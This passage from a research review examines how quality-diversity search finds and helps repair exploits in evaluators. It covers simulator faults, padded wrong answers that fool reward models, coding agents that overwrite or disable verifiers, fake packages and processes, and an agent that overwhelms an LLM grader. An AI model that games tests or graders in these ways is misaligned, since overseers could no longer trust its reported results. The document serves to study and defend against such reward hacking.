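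Le Tolguenec and colleagues report no capture by noise in their six tasks, three mazes and three robot-control problems, and curiosity found rewarded solutions in all of them. But seeking unpredictability differs from seeking coverage. Few robots stopped in the middle of one winding maze, because its corridors resembled those the network had already learned to predict. Le Tolguenec and colleagues also suggest that when a robot arm stacks boxes, curiosity may favor throwing boxes or rotating the gripper over reaching new positions.

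Curiosity should also favor simulator faults, even when they do not raise the score. When the physics software suddenly throws a body into the air, the network has not learned to predict the motion, so the search earns a reward. This reward fades if the fault always acts the same way, because the network eventually learns to predict it. But if the outcome is chaotic, the fault works like the random screen and can hold the search indefinitely.

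### Hand-made and learned descriptors

Designers can let a neural network learn a descriptor instead of choosing one. Le Tolguenec and colleagues compared several descriptors. For the mazes, their hand-made descriptor was the robot's final position and velocity, and a broader one used everything the robot sensed at the end, including its distance to the nearest wall in 32 directions. Novelty search covered fewer final positions with the broader descriptor, and in one maze coverage seemed to level off at a lower total. A small step past a corner can change many wall distances at once, so robots that stop close together may count as very different.

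Le Tolguenec and colleagues also tested AURORA, an algorithm that learns its descriptor during the search. It trains a network to compress a robot's trajectory into a few numbers and reconstruct the trajectory from them, and uses those numbers as the descriptor. AURORA found no rewarded solution in any of the six tasks. This is weak evidence against learned descriptors, because novelty search with local competition also failed in all six with a hand-made one. The researchers also gave AURORA only 40 percent of each trajectory to save computing time, and they measured coverage with hand-chosen features, which favors searches that use the same features.

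Both hand-made and learned descriptors can be exploited. Foot contact was hand-made, while the text embeddings that rewarded padding came from a trained network. Exploits of hand-made descriptors may be easier for a designer to notice because these descriptors have a readable meaning. Cully's team could identify a cell that they thought should stay empty and watch what filled it. No one can point to the region of an embedding space where a correct answer followed by a story about a dog would fall, so someone has to read the answers to find such an exploit.

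A learned descriptor also tends to depend on more of the solution, which gives a search more features to vary without lowering the score. Chen and colleagues tried several embedding models and got similar quality and diversity with each. But they kept the reward model in place during these tests, so the results don't show whether some embeddings are harder to exploit with padding.

### Which exploits require diversity pressure

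Some exploits exist only because the designers added a second target, the reward for variety. One way to identify them is to remove that reward and check whether the solution keeps any advantage. Padding keeps none, because the answer check gives the same reward with or without it. The two-city strategy also disappears, since the model trained on reward alone settled on Tokyo. A random screen attracts only a search that rewards prediction error.

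The elbow walk depends on diversity pressure to survive. A search for speed alone would keep it only if it were faster than the gaits that use the feet, while MAP-Elites keeps it because it has its own cell. A lucky score can mislead any search that keeps its best result, but only a search with a descriptor can store a solution in the wrong niche because of a lucky reading.

A simulator fault exists whether or not the search rewards variety. Single-objective search exploits the fault only when doing so raises the score, but diversity pressure can also reward a fault that throws a robot backwards, if the robot lands somewhere new. When researchers count the exploits that each kind of search finds, they should list flaws in the diversity measure separately from flaws in the scoring formula, simulator and test harness. Otherwise, a search under diversity pressure could appear better at finding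 faults only because its diversity measure added more of them.

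## Direct comparisons with single-objective and random search

Researchers can test whether diversity pressure multiplies exploits by running a search that uses it and another kind of search on the same evaluator, then counting the exploits each finds. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways of comparing searches. Researchers can give every method the same budget and compare the results, which suits questions about the number and variety of exploits. They can also set a target and compare how much search each method needs to reach it, which suits questions about speed. Few researchers have done either with exploits. The two closest tests, one on a hockey game and one on a model that grades reasoning, both appeared in 2026.

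### Ways to score in a hockey game

Testers at Electronic Arts, a video game company, search the ice hockey game NHL 26 for ways to score too easily against the computer-controlled goalie. They have to search again whenever developers change the goalie. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) automated part of this work with reinforcement learning. A neural network controls one forward who faces the goalie alone. It earns a reward for each goal, with smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer and for taking promising shots. It has only a human player's controls and acts once every five frames, so it cannot win through superhuman reactions. Scoring shows good play only if the goalie behaves sensibly, so the goalie is part of the evaluator, as the opposing programs were in the five-in-a-row matches.

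As a control, Fuchs and colleagues repeated ordinary training 20 times from different random starts. Nine runs learned a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other eleven learned a backhand shot from the right. Testers using this method would have to wait for developers to fix those two strategies before further training was likely to reveal another.

The new method, RAID, applies diversity pressure by withholding reward. It trains forwards one after another, and the first learns in the ordinary way. When a forward stops improving, RAID lets it score 100 goals and records the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot. Later forwards earn nothing for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of that position. For example, if the recorded strategy is a backhand from 4 metres in front of the goal, a backhand from one metre further left earns nothing,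 but a wrist shot from the original spot still earns the full reward. RAID does not record strategies that score on fewer than 10 percent of attempts.

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice on a single PC, for 10 forwards in 14 hours and for 30 forwards in 48 hours. In its first 10 forwards, RAID found both strategies from the control runs and eight more. When the researchers first showed RAID's results to the development team, human testers had already found six of the strategies in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an older version of the game in which those exploits still worked.

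The budgets were not matched. Each control run took between 16 and 152 minutes, so the 20 runs took between 5 and 51 hours in total. But the control had twice as many training runs as the shorter RAID search and still produced only two strategies. If ordinary training found a third strategy in 14 percent of runs, the chance of it never appearing in 20 runs would be about 5 percent, so any other strategies are probably rare.

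The control runs also show that estimates based on a single kind of search can miss flaws. No strategy appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that another run would produce a new strategy is zero. That may be nearly right for ordinary training, but the goalie had at least eight more weaknesses of the kind RAID counts.

Of the four ways to count exploits, RAID counts niches, each a type of shot from a circle 2 metres in radius. Fuchs and colleagues note that users could widen the radius to 4 metres, which would merge some of the strategies. They do not report how many separate faults in the goalie the ten strategies use. Two strategies, a backhand and a snapshot, shoot from almost the same spot but need approaches from opposite sides, so they may use different faults, while other strategies may share a fault.

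RAID found fewer new strategies as it went on. In the longer search, all of the first ten forwards reached the 10 percent threshold, then six of the next ten and three of the last ten. At the average pace of 1.6 hours per forward, a new strategy took 1.6 hours to find at the start and more than 5 hours at the end. Fuchs and colleagues attribute the decline to earlier forwards having found most of the strong strategies, and they stopped the search by hand. In each of the two searches, the eighth forward found a strategy that the other search missed.

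The exclusion rule missed some behavior. The software at first recorded a position only when a forward shot the puck, so when one forward learned to score without shooting, its strategy never entered the list. Later forwards could earn the full reward for repeating it. The researchers fixed this by recording the puck's last position before the goal. Another forward shot from one of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots lay outside the 2-metre circle around their average position, so later forwards still earned rewards for repeating those. If the two places were 6 metres apart and the forward used them equally often, the average would lie 3 metres from both, and the next forward could learn the same behavior. These flaws in the diversity measure could make a search appear to find more strategies than it has.

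RAID also cannot distinguish exploits from the ways of scoring that designers intended, so a person has to review the list of strategies. Fuchs and colleagues do not reveal which strategies the development team judged to be exploits, since players could use them. The six matches are therefore a firm result, but it is unknown whether the other strategies are exploits.

### Padding that fools a grader of reasoning

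The second test concerns process reward models, which are neural networks that grade a language model's solution step by step, giving each step a score between 0 and 1. Developers combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution, commonly by taking the average or the lowest. They use this score to choose among solutions or as a reward in training.

Extra steps can raise an average. Adding *m* steps with an average score of *u* to *k* steps with an average score of *r* changes the overall average by

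m / (k + m) × (u − r)

Suppose a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.80. Replacing the last step with a wrong answer that scores 0.40 lowers the average to 0.70. Adding four fluent sentences that claim to check the work, each scoring 0.95, then raises the average to 0.825, so the wrong solution outscores the correct one. The lowest score, by contrast, falls from 0.80 to 0.40, and adding text can't raise it.

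Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits like this. They started from correct solutions to grade-school math problems and counted an edit as an exploit if it made the final answer wrong and raised the reward model's score by any amount. Their grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five strengths. The edits add an overconfident conclusion, add checking steps, put formal mathematical wording around the wrong result, slightly alter the final number or repeat the wrong answer. MAP-Elites used 45 evaluations per problem, five on starting edits and 40 on mutations.

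On the model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with averaged scores, MAP-Elites found 44 exploits across 107 problems. The largest raised the score by 0.294. Shihab and Afrin gave three other searches the same 45 evaluations per problem. Single-objective search pursued only the strongest edit, random search tried arbitrary edits, and full enumeration went through the whole grid. They also repeated the comparison on 54 problems and averaged the best score increase from each problem.

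| Search | Exploit coverage | Exploit coverage, 54 problems | Average best increase, 54 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| Single-objective | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.009 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Full enumeration | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.024 |

In the first comparison, MAP-Elites found exploits in 10 cells and single-objective search in 3, but random search and enumeration each found them in 12. Diversity pressure clearly beat single-objective search but did no better than trying edits without guidance. Single-objective search also had the lowest average score increase, although it optimized only for score.

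The small grid explains much of this. Forty-five evaluations are enough to try all 25 cells with 20 left over. Random search that picks cells evenly misses any given cell on a given problem only 16 percent of the time, and it had many problems to try. The searcher also chooses the cell directly, because the descriptor is the kind and strength of the edit. In most quality-diversity tasks, the search learns which cell a solution belongs to only after running it, and many cells are hard to reach. Shihab and Afrin conclude that their experiment does not show a need for quality-diversity search at this scale. The experiment also does not show that random search would match quality-diversity search on a harder grid, such as the 15,625-cell map of robot gaits.

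Most of the occupied cells seem to come from one mechanism, the averaging. Padding dominated the archive, and in a later run on half of the problems, all 20 exploits came from added checking steps. Other kinds of edit must also have succeeded in the full run, because one kind can fill at most five cells and MAP-Elites occupied ten. But most of the other kinds also add text, so they could raise the average in the same way.

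A control experiment supports this. Shihab and Afrin replaced the five deceptive kinds of edit with five mechanical ones that also changed the final number. Two added harmless text, which was contentless filler or a restatement of the goal. The other three corrupted the reasoning by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the two numbers in a calculation. The search found 47 exploits, all from the two edits that added text. When Shihab and Afrin scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, a search with the original edits found 1 exploit instead of 44. By the three measures, the audit found 44 exploits, 10 niches and probably one main mechanism.

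The pattern differed on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Averaged scores gave 41 exploits and a coverage of 0.32, and the lowest-step rule still gave 19 exploits. Padding alone cannot explain those 19, because added steps never raise the lowest score. The edits must have rewritten the weakest step, so the harder problems probably expose a second mechanism. It was much weaker. The largest increase was 0.020, compared with 0.232 under averaging.

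Coverage also depends on how large an increase must be to count as an exploit. MAP-Elites exploited the Qwen model on 18 of 107 grade-school problems when any increase counted, on 9 when the increase had to exceed 0.05, and on 3 when it had to exceed 0.2. A second grader, from the RLHFlow project, had 645 exploits and full coverage of the grid, but the largest increase was 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would reduce its coverage to zero.

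### Faults in trained controllers

Researchers have compared diversity pressure with random search more often when testing policies, the programs that reinforcement learning produces to choose actions. The search varies the starting situation to find cases in which the policy fails. These failures are not exploits in the sense used here, because the search was designed to find them and does not get a high score through a flaw in its own evaluator. The problem is still similar, since the search has to find rare faults in a system that usually works.

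*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods of testing policies on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs over obstacles and driving a taxi on a grid. MAP-Elites searched for situations in which the policy earned little reward, novelty search looked only for new behavior, MDPFuzz favored unfamiliar sequences of states, and the fourth method ran random tests. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 10 random starts. The table shows how many failure-causing situations each method found compared with random tests.

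| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Spacecraft landing | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about equal |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Because the budgets were equal, these figures also compare the share of all tests that ended in failure. MAP-Elites beat random testing on every task, but novelty search did worse than random testing on the taxi task. Novelty search also varied more between runs, which Mazouni and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the starting population. The choice of descriptors also mattered a great deal. On the walking task, the researchers tried four pairs, such as the distance covered and the angle of the body. Depending on the pair, novelty search found from about 20 percent fewer to 90 percent more failures than random testing, while MAP-Elites found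 11.5 to 30 percent more.

Finding more failures did not reliably mean finding more kinds of failure. Mazouni and colleagues mapped all the results onto a 50 × 50 grid of behaviors and counted the cells that contained a failure. On the landing task, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more of these cells than random testing, and novelty search filled 138 percent more. On the other two tasks, no method filled many more or fewer cells than random testing, even where it had found many more failures.

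A second measure, which did not use the descriptor, gave the opposite result on the landing task. The researchers measured how far each failure's final state was from the three most similar final states. These distances were up to 30 percent smaller under MAP-Elites and novelty search than under random testing, so the failures ended more alike. The descriptor records where and how fast the spacecraft first touches the ground, but the policy may then have to glide to the landing pad. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain. If they are right, the searches filled many niches with one type of crash, much as the graded solutions filled many cells with padding.

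Mazouni and colleagues compared diversity pressure with random search, but not with a single-objective search for the worst failure.

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for football levels in which TiZero, a strong program trained for 45 days, plays badly. A level sets the starting positions of 20 players and the ball. The archive has 8,160 cells, one for each combination of 160 ball positions and 51 weaker or earlier opponents. A level scores highly if the opponent does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself from the same start, so a high-scoring level shows a mistake that a weaker program avoids.

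The search found positions in which TiZero misunderstood the offside rule, failed to score near the opposing goal or put the ball into its own net. Samvelyan and colleagues compared the method with two controls that drew random levels. One kept the best levels in an archive but did not breed from them, and the other had no archive. This design separates the effect of keeping varied solutions from the effect of building on them, which few other studies do. But the researchers measured how badly TiZero did, not how many niches contained a distinct weakness, and they identified the three kinds of mistake by watching the levels. Samvelyan (2024) notes in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the comparison also rests on three random starts.

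### Programs that language models evolve

In recent systems, a language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator scores them, and the system stores the best for the model to edit into new candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three such systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from the task description alone. The three systems differ in how they choose which programs to edit. All of them combine a stored population with selection by score, so they are not a pure case of diversity pressure. But Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs to look for exploits, which few comparisons do.

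Oved and colleagues ran each system 40 times on five tasks, with 200 candidate programs per run. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. AdaEvolve's best program scored about five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of the 300, and the evaluator accepted it. When they admitted only programs that scheduled every transaction, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from 406 percent to 2 percent.

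The exploit was rare but spread quickly once a run found it. Only 3 of 120 runs on this task ended with an exploiting program in first place. In the worst of these runs, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Selection by score had copied one mechanism many times, so counting programs would have overstated the number of faults.

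The independent samples apparently did not include this exploit, but that is weak evidence about which method finds exploits sooner. Editing a stored program uses far more text than writing a new one, because the model has to read the program and part of the archive first. On the scheduling task, Oved and colleagues counted about 820 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for the three evolutionary systems together and about 38 million for the 8,000 independent samples. If independent sampling found the exploit at the same rate per token as the evolutionary systems, it would find it 0.14 times on average with 38 million tokens, so it would probably miss the exploit even at that rate.

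The number of exploits varied with the evaluator and the language model. On a task about serving requests to a language model, the best program in 22 of 120 runs answered as few as 2 percent of requests. In two geometry tasks whose evaluators check their own output, none of the 120 runs per task ended with an exploit. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

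These experiments also show why a comparison needs many runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same group, reports expected best scores on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. AdaEvolve led when each system had one run, but EvoX led when each had 40. Two runs of RAID are enough to show that it finds more strategies than ordinary training, because the gap is so large, but too few to estimate how many it usually finds.

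Branching without a reward for variety has no consistent effect on exploits. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 software systems, gave them visible tests of individual features, and then ran hidden tests that combined those features. It measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates, though this difference also includes honest failures to make features work together. The paper compares a tree search that develops several branches, a single chain of edits, and a chain that always returns to its best version.

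With the coding agent Claude Code, the difference was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. With Codex, the tree search did best on the hidden tests, and with OpenCode it had the largest difference. None of the strategies keeps an archive of different behaviors, and none stopped the agents from exploiting the tests. Zhao and colleagues measure the size of the difference, not the number of ways the agents caused it, so their results are evidence about how much the agents exploited the tests but not about how many flaws they found.

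Two further tests compare quality-diversity search with single-objective search on performance alone, which is relevant because an optimizer does not distinguish a strong exploit from any other high-scoring solution. *Loreley* (2026) describes a system that edits whole software repositories and keeps several versions alive. Over seven repetitions with 48 editing jobs each, it did no better on a separate final test than a search that kept only the current best version. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), quality-diversity search found a higher best score than single-objective search when both explored the same set of behaviors, which a neural network had encoded in advance. Diversity pressure can therefore produce higher scores, and perhaps stronger exploits, but a short search may end before the alternatives it preserves lead to better solutions.

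### Number, variety and speed

No study has measured all four counts for quality-diversity, single-objective and random search on the same evaluator. The closest comparisons cover different parts of the question.

| Experiment | What it counts | Against single-objective search | Against random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, hockey | niches | 10 against 2 | not tested |
| Reward-model audit | niches | 10 against 3 | 10 against 12 |
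| Policy testing, MAP-Elites | share of tests that fail | not tested | 12 to 206% higher |
| Policy testing, novelty search | share of tests that fail | not tested | from 23% lower to 152% higher |

Nobody has reported what share of candidates are exploits under diversity pressure and under single-objective search with equal budgets, which is the comparison that matters most for the number of exploits. The scheduling runs show that selection by score can turn more than a third of a run's candidates into copies of one exploit. A single-objective search might therefore easily produce more exploiting solutions than one with diversity pressure, as the earlier model with invented probabilities predicts. Diversity pressure usually finds more failures than random testing, but not always, as the taxi task shows.

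In both tests against single-objective search, diversity pressure produced at least three times as much variety. Part of this advantage comes from how strategies were counted. RAID withholds reward for strategies within 2 metres of earlier ones and then counts strategies that are at least 2 metres apart, so a method without this rule would be at a disadvantage even if it found the same number of faults. The six matches with human testers are better evidence, because the testers did not use that rule. But they don't show that ordinary training missed six separate faults, since Fuchs and colleagues don't say whether the two strategies from the control runs were among the six.

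The evidence that diversity pressure finds more mechanisms is weaker. Shihab and Afrin examined their occupied cells and found mostly padding, and Mazouni and colleagues compared final states and found that the varied landings ended in similar crashes. Random search and enumeration also matched MAP-Elites in the audit. Diversity pressure may therefore help most in finding new mechanisms when a single-objective search keeps settling on the same few solutions and there are too many niches to try one by one. The hockey game is the only tested case that clearly meets the first condition, and that study had no random search.

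RAID cannot find its first exploit any sooner than ordinary training, because its first forward trains the same way. Its advantage begins with the later strategies. Given the frequencies in the control, a tester would need about three ordinary runs on average to see both common strategies, and 20 runs did not produce a third. RAID produced ten strategies in ten runs, at about 1.4 hours each.

Neither the audit nor the policy tests report how many evaluations each method needed to find its first fault. A diversity method could find its first exploit sooner than random search and still be slower than single-objective search, which can itself be several times faster than random search. *Where World Models Break* (2026) looked for inputs on which a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, fails badly. Within 64 queries, random search reached a set level of failure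 in 10.9 percent of runs. GP-UCB, which uses earlier results to estimate where the score might be highest, reached it in 40.6 percent, and the paper's own method, BasinLens, in 54.7 percent. If the chance per query were constant, random search would need about 550 queries on average and GP-UCB about 120. No experiment has yet directly tested whether a diversity method finds its first exploit sooner than single-objective search.

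## Using an archive of exploits to find and repair faults

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher, was evolving a controller for the system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the numbers rolled over and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. This earned a perfect score because zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

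According to Lehman and colleagues, this experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, by searching for bugs and unusual behavior, and to clarify what a system should do. Researchers later counted his papers among the early works of search-based software engineering, which applies optimizers to software development. An exploit serves as a bug report for someone who wants a correct simulator, so diversity pressure could help with diagnosis by producing several different reports from one search.

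### What an archive adds to one exploit

A single exploit proves that a fault exists, and an archive also shows the conditions under which it can be exploited. For example, if thrown robots fill every cell for light bodies and none for heavy ones, the designer might suspect a corrective push that ignores mass.

An archive can also reveal weaker faults that a search for the single best score would miss because it settles on the strongest one. The nearest evidence comes from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which covers 40 tasks whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters. Rajan damaged each task's correct output in many ways, for example by scaling it, adding noise or shuffling its rows. On 5 of the 40 tasks, the grader accepted a clearly wrong output. One grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table,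 so it accepted tables in which the locations of the best values were missing. Language models told to pass the graders by a shortcut had beaten none of these five, so undirected variation exposed faults that a deliberate search for shortcuts had missed.

Rajan's method lists variations in advance and keeps no archive, so its results support the use of variety in general, and MAP-Elites only by analogy. Because the method starts from correct answers, it can also miss exploits far from them. On another task, a language model read the grader and found that it could regenerate the hidden answer from the grader's fixed random seed. Testing damaged copies of a correct output would not reveal that exploit.

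The size of the search space affects which search method to use. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares methods of finding crashes in trained agents. A quality-diversity method ranked third on two small control tasks but second on CARLA, a driving simulator, where it beat random testing. The paper still recommends random testing as a baseline because it triggers many crashes.

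### A worked repair

Suppose a team scores simulated robots on how far they travel in ten seconds and suspects that the simulator has faults. The team could proceed as follows.

1. **Search and keep a log.** The team runs MAP-Elites on a 5 × 5 grid of height and mass, and records every candidate as well as the final elites.
2. **Inspect the elites.** The team watches all 25. Nine are thrown across the floor, three twitch their way forward at impossible speed, and thirteen move honestly. The best honest robot gallops 5 metres.
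3. **Group the exploits by mechanism.** On a copy of the simulator, the team repairs only the floor correction and reruns the twelve exploits. Eight thrown robots stop moving. The ninth still covers 6 metres because it also twitches, so it used both faults.
4. **Patch and check.** The team repairs both faults and reruns the thirteen honest robots. If their distances change much, the patch is too broad.
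5. **Search again from fresh starts.** The old archive is no use as a starting point, because its scores came from the faulty simulator. The new search finds four heavy robots that slide 4.5 metres by touching the floor too briefly for friction to apply. Thrown robots had held those cells before.
6. **Repeat** until several searches find nothing new.

A search for distance alone would probably have found the thrown robots first, then the twitching ones, and then settled on the galloping robot. The galloping robot travelled 5 metres and the sliders 4.5, so the team might never have seen the friction fault. MAP-Elites found it because the sliders competed only with robots of similar build, and a heavy robot that exploits no fault covers only 2 metres.

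How much time an archive saves depends on how the faults overlap. If five faults occupy separate cells, one search can reveal them all and a second can check the repairs, while a single-objective search needs at least six rounds. If the strongest fault can be exploited in every cell, its exploits can fill the archive and hide the other faults until it is repaired. The log helps in that case because it may contain exploits that the archive discarded.

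*Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports measurements of a process similar to step 3. One test used a checker for tool calls, the structured messages with which a language model asks another program to act. A deliberately faulty checker accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Adding a check on the tool's name reduced this to 374. Further checks on the argument values, unexpected fields, duplicate fields and exact format reduced it to 187, 124, 62 and 0. The 437 exploits therefore came from five missing checks, and checking the argument values removed the most. These figures depend on the order of the repairs, because a call that uses two faults is rejected as soon as either is fixed. The final zero covers only the 500 generated calls.

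One exploit can also change the scores of other candidates, so the team should rerun each exploit in a clean copy of the evaluator. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and after that the other candidates also got perfect scores. An archive built under those conditions would have seemed to contain many exploits, but nearly all the entries would have been ordinary broken programs.

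### Checking that a repair spares honest solutions

A patch that blocks exploits can also reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for coding tasks whose existing tests accepted wrong answers, then ran each new test on the task's correct solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. In a run without this check, a second language model judged that 7 of 8 faulty tasks had been repaired. When Rajan ran the tests on the exploits and the correct solutions, only 1 of the 8 repairs worked.

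One correct solution may not be enough for this check. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe a repaired checker that accepted all 11 saved solutions to a task but blocked a new, equally legitimate one because it no longer collected a file that the new solution needed. They found the problem only by having a model solve the task from scratch.

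The honest elites in an archive might help check whether a repaired evaluator still accepts legitimate solutions. They differ from each other by design, so they should cover more of the legitimate ways to do a task than a few reference solutions do. The classifier that learned to reject fooling pictures and then rejected recognizable Picbreeder images would probably have failed this check. No study seems to have tested archives for this purpose.

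### Repairing in a batch or after every search

Fuchs and colleagues favor collecting many exploits at once so that testers don't have to wait for a repair to the goalie between runs. But an experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that a large batch does not replace repeated searching.

The study used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which a language model uses a computer's command line and a program called a verifier checks the result. The researchers first isolated each verifier so that the model could not tamper with it directly. An attacking model that could read the verifier's code then looked for ways to pass without doing the task, and a second model repaired the verifier. In the batch version, the attacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on the same verifier, and the second model then made one repair. In the repeated version, the attacker started again after every accepted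 repair, for up to 15 rounds. Finally, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attacked the repaired verifiers and could also read their code.

| Repair | Attacks that succeed | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One batch repair, unchecked | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| One batch repair, checked against honest solutions | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repeated search and repair, checked | 63.1% | 91.2% |

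Repeated search blocked more attacks than either batch repair, and it kept nearly as many honest solutions as the checked batch repair. Some of its advantage may come from making more repairs, since the batch version made only one.

One task, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, shows how a batch of exploits can miss faults. After the first repair, the attacker disabled the function that compared answers. The repairing model added a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the program early. Some of these exploits targeted code added by earlier repairs, so searching the original verifier could not have found them. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts against the batch-repaired verifier and in none against the repeatedly repaired one.

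Zeng and colleagues also did not reward the attacker for finding different exploits, so a batch could contain 15 versions of one trick. The gap might be smaller with an archive of distinct exploits. In one task they examined, a model had to set up a virtual display, and different attempts passed with fake software packages, a fake running process or a fake command that printed the expected answer. All three worked on the original verifier, so a varied batch could have exposed them together. It is probably sensible to run a varied search in each round, with more rounds after the repairs.

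Sometimes patching one exploit is enough. During ordinary training on *Gaia2* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for language-model agents, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its messages. This overwhelmed the language model grading them, which then approved wrong answers. The researchers added a general check on style and saw no further exploitation in follow-up training. They did not need an archive because ordinary training had already exposed the fault.

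### What coverage can certify

Shihab and Afrin, who audited the model that grades reasoning step by step, show that after a round of repairs, a team can learn little from the share of repaired cells about how bad the remaining exploits could be. They measure an exploit's severity by how much it raises the grader's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a cell's severity by its worst possible exploit.

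Suppose a team has repaired a share ρ of the cells and can prove that no exploit in them is more severe than ε. Let U be the highest severity in the other cells, including any increase that the repair itself caused. Then:

- average severity ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U
- share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ
- worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U

In a grid of 25 cells with ε = 0.02 and U = 0.30, repairing 20 cells limits the average severity to 0.076, and repairing 24 limits it to about 0.031. The share of cells above 0.02 falls from at most 20 percent to at most 4 percent. But the worst case can be 0.30 either way, because the most severe exploit may be in an unrepaired cell. No formula that uses only the share of repaired cells can give a lower limit on the worst case, because if every cell starts out equally severe, repairing all but one leaves the maximum unchanged.

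Shihab and Afrin tested this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, the highest set to 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid, then set the severity of each cell it had reached to 0.0167 to simulate a perfect repair.

| Evaluations | Cells reached and repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
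| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.0167 |

Repairing 96 percent of the cells still left 62 percent of the original danger. Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search reached another quarter of the grid but not the worst remaining cell. When 99.8 percent of the cells had been repaired, one was left, with a severity of 0.15. The test assumes perfect repairs, so it checks only how the remaining danger depends on coverage, and real repairs would do worse.

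The assumption about ε is also hard to satisfy, because a search can fail to find an exploit that exists in a cell. A proof that the cell has none would have to cover every solution in it.

### Distance to the nearest audited case

A limit on the worst case requires knowledge of the gaps between the tested cases. Shihab and Afrin give the condition

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the highest severity among the audited cases after the repair. The number r is the largest distance from any possible exploit to the nearest audited case, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance.

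For example, a team has patched the floor fault and wants an upper bound on the distance a robot can still gain by being thrown. The robot's foot can start between 0 and 8 millimetres below the floor. The team tests depths of 0, 4 and 8 millimetres, and none adds more than 0.1 metres to the robot's distance. Suppose the gain changes by at most 0.5 metres per millimetre of depth. Every possible depth is within 2 millimetres of a tested one, so the remaining gain is at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1 metres.

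If the team also tests 1, 2 and 3 millimetres and again finds gains of at most 0.1 metres, the limit stays at 1.1 metres, because a depth of 6 millimetres is still 2 millimetres from the nearest test. Testing only 2 and 6 millimetres instead would have halved the largest gap and lowered the limit to 0.6 metres.

Shihab and Afrin applied the formula to their grader with L = 0.46 and ε = 0.02. They counted a distance of 1 between different kinds of edit and 0.25 for each step in an edit's strength. Auditing the 5 most severe cells gave a limit of 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, as did auditing 10, 15 or 20 cells. The limit fell to 0.02 only when the audit included all 25 cells.

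They present these numbers as an illustration, not a guarantee. Their value of L is the steepest change they observed, and the true value could be larger. The grid also does not measure how far apart two differently worded edits of the same kind are, so a distance of zero on the grid does not mean the audit has covered every possible wording.

Simulator faults may be harder still. If the throw starts abruptly at a certain depth, L is very large and the limit is useless. A team would then have to find that depth in the code, which requires understanding the mechanism.

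### Retraining the grader on its own exploits

Shihab and Afrin also tested whether an archive helps repair a learned grader. They split 107 math problems into 53 for repair and 54 for evaluation. On the repair problems, MAP-Elites found 20 exploits, all of them padded wrong solutions. The researchers then retrained a small set of extra parameters in the grader for 60 steps, so that it would score each wrong solution below the correct original. Another term in the training objective held the grader's scores on ordinary solutions close to their earlier values. They then ran new searches for exploits against the retrained grader on the evaluation problems.

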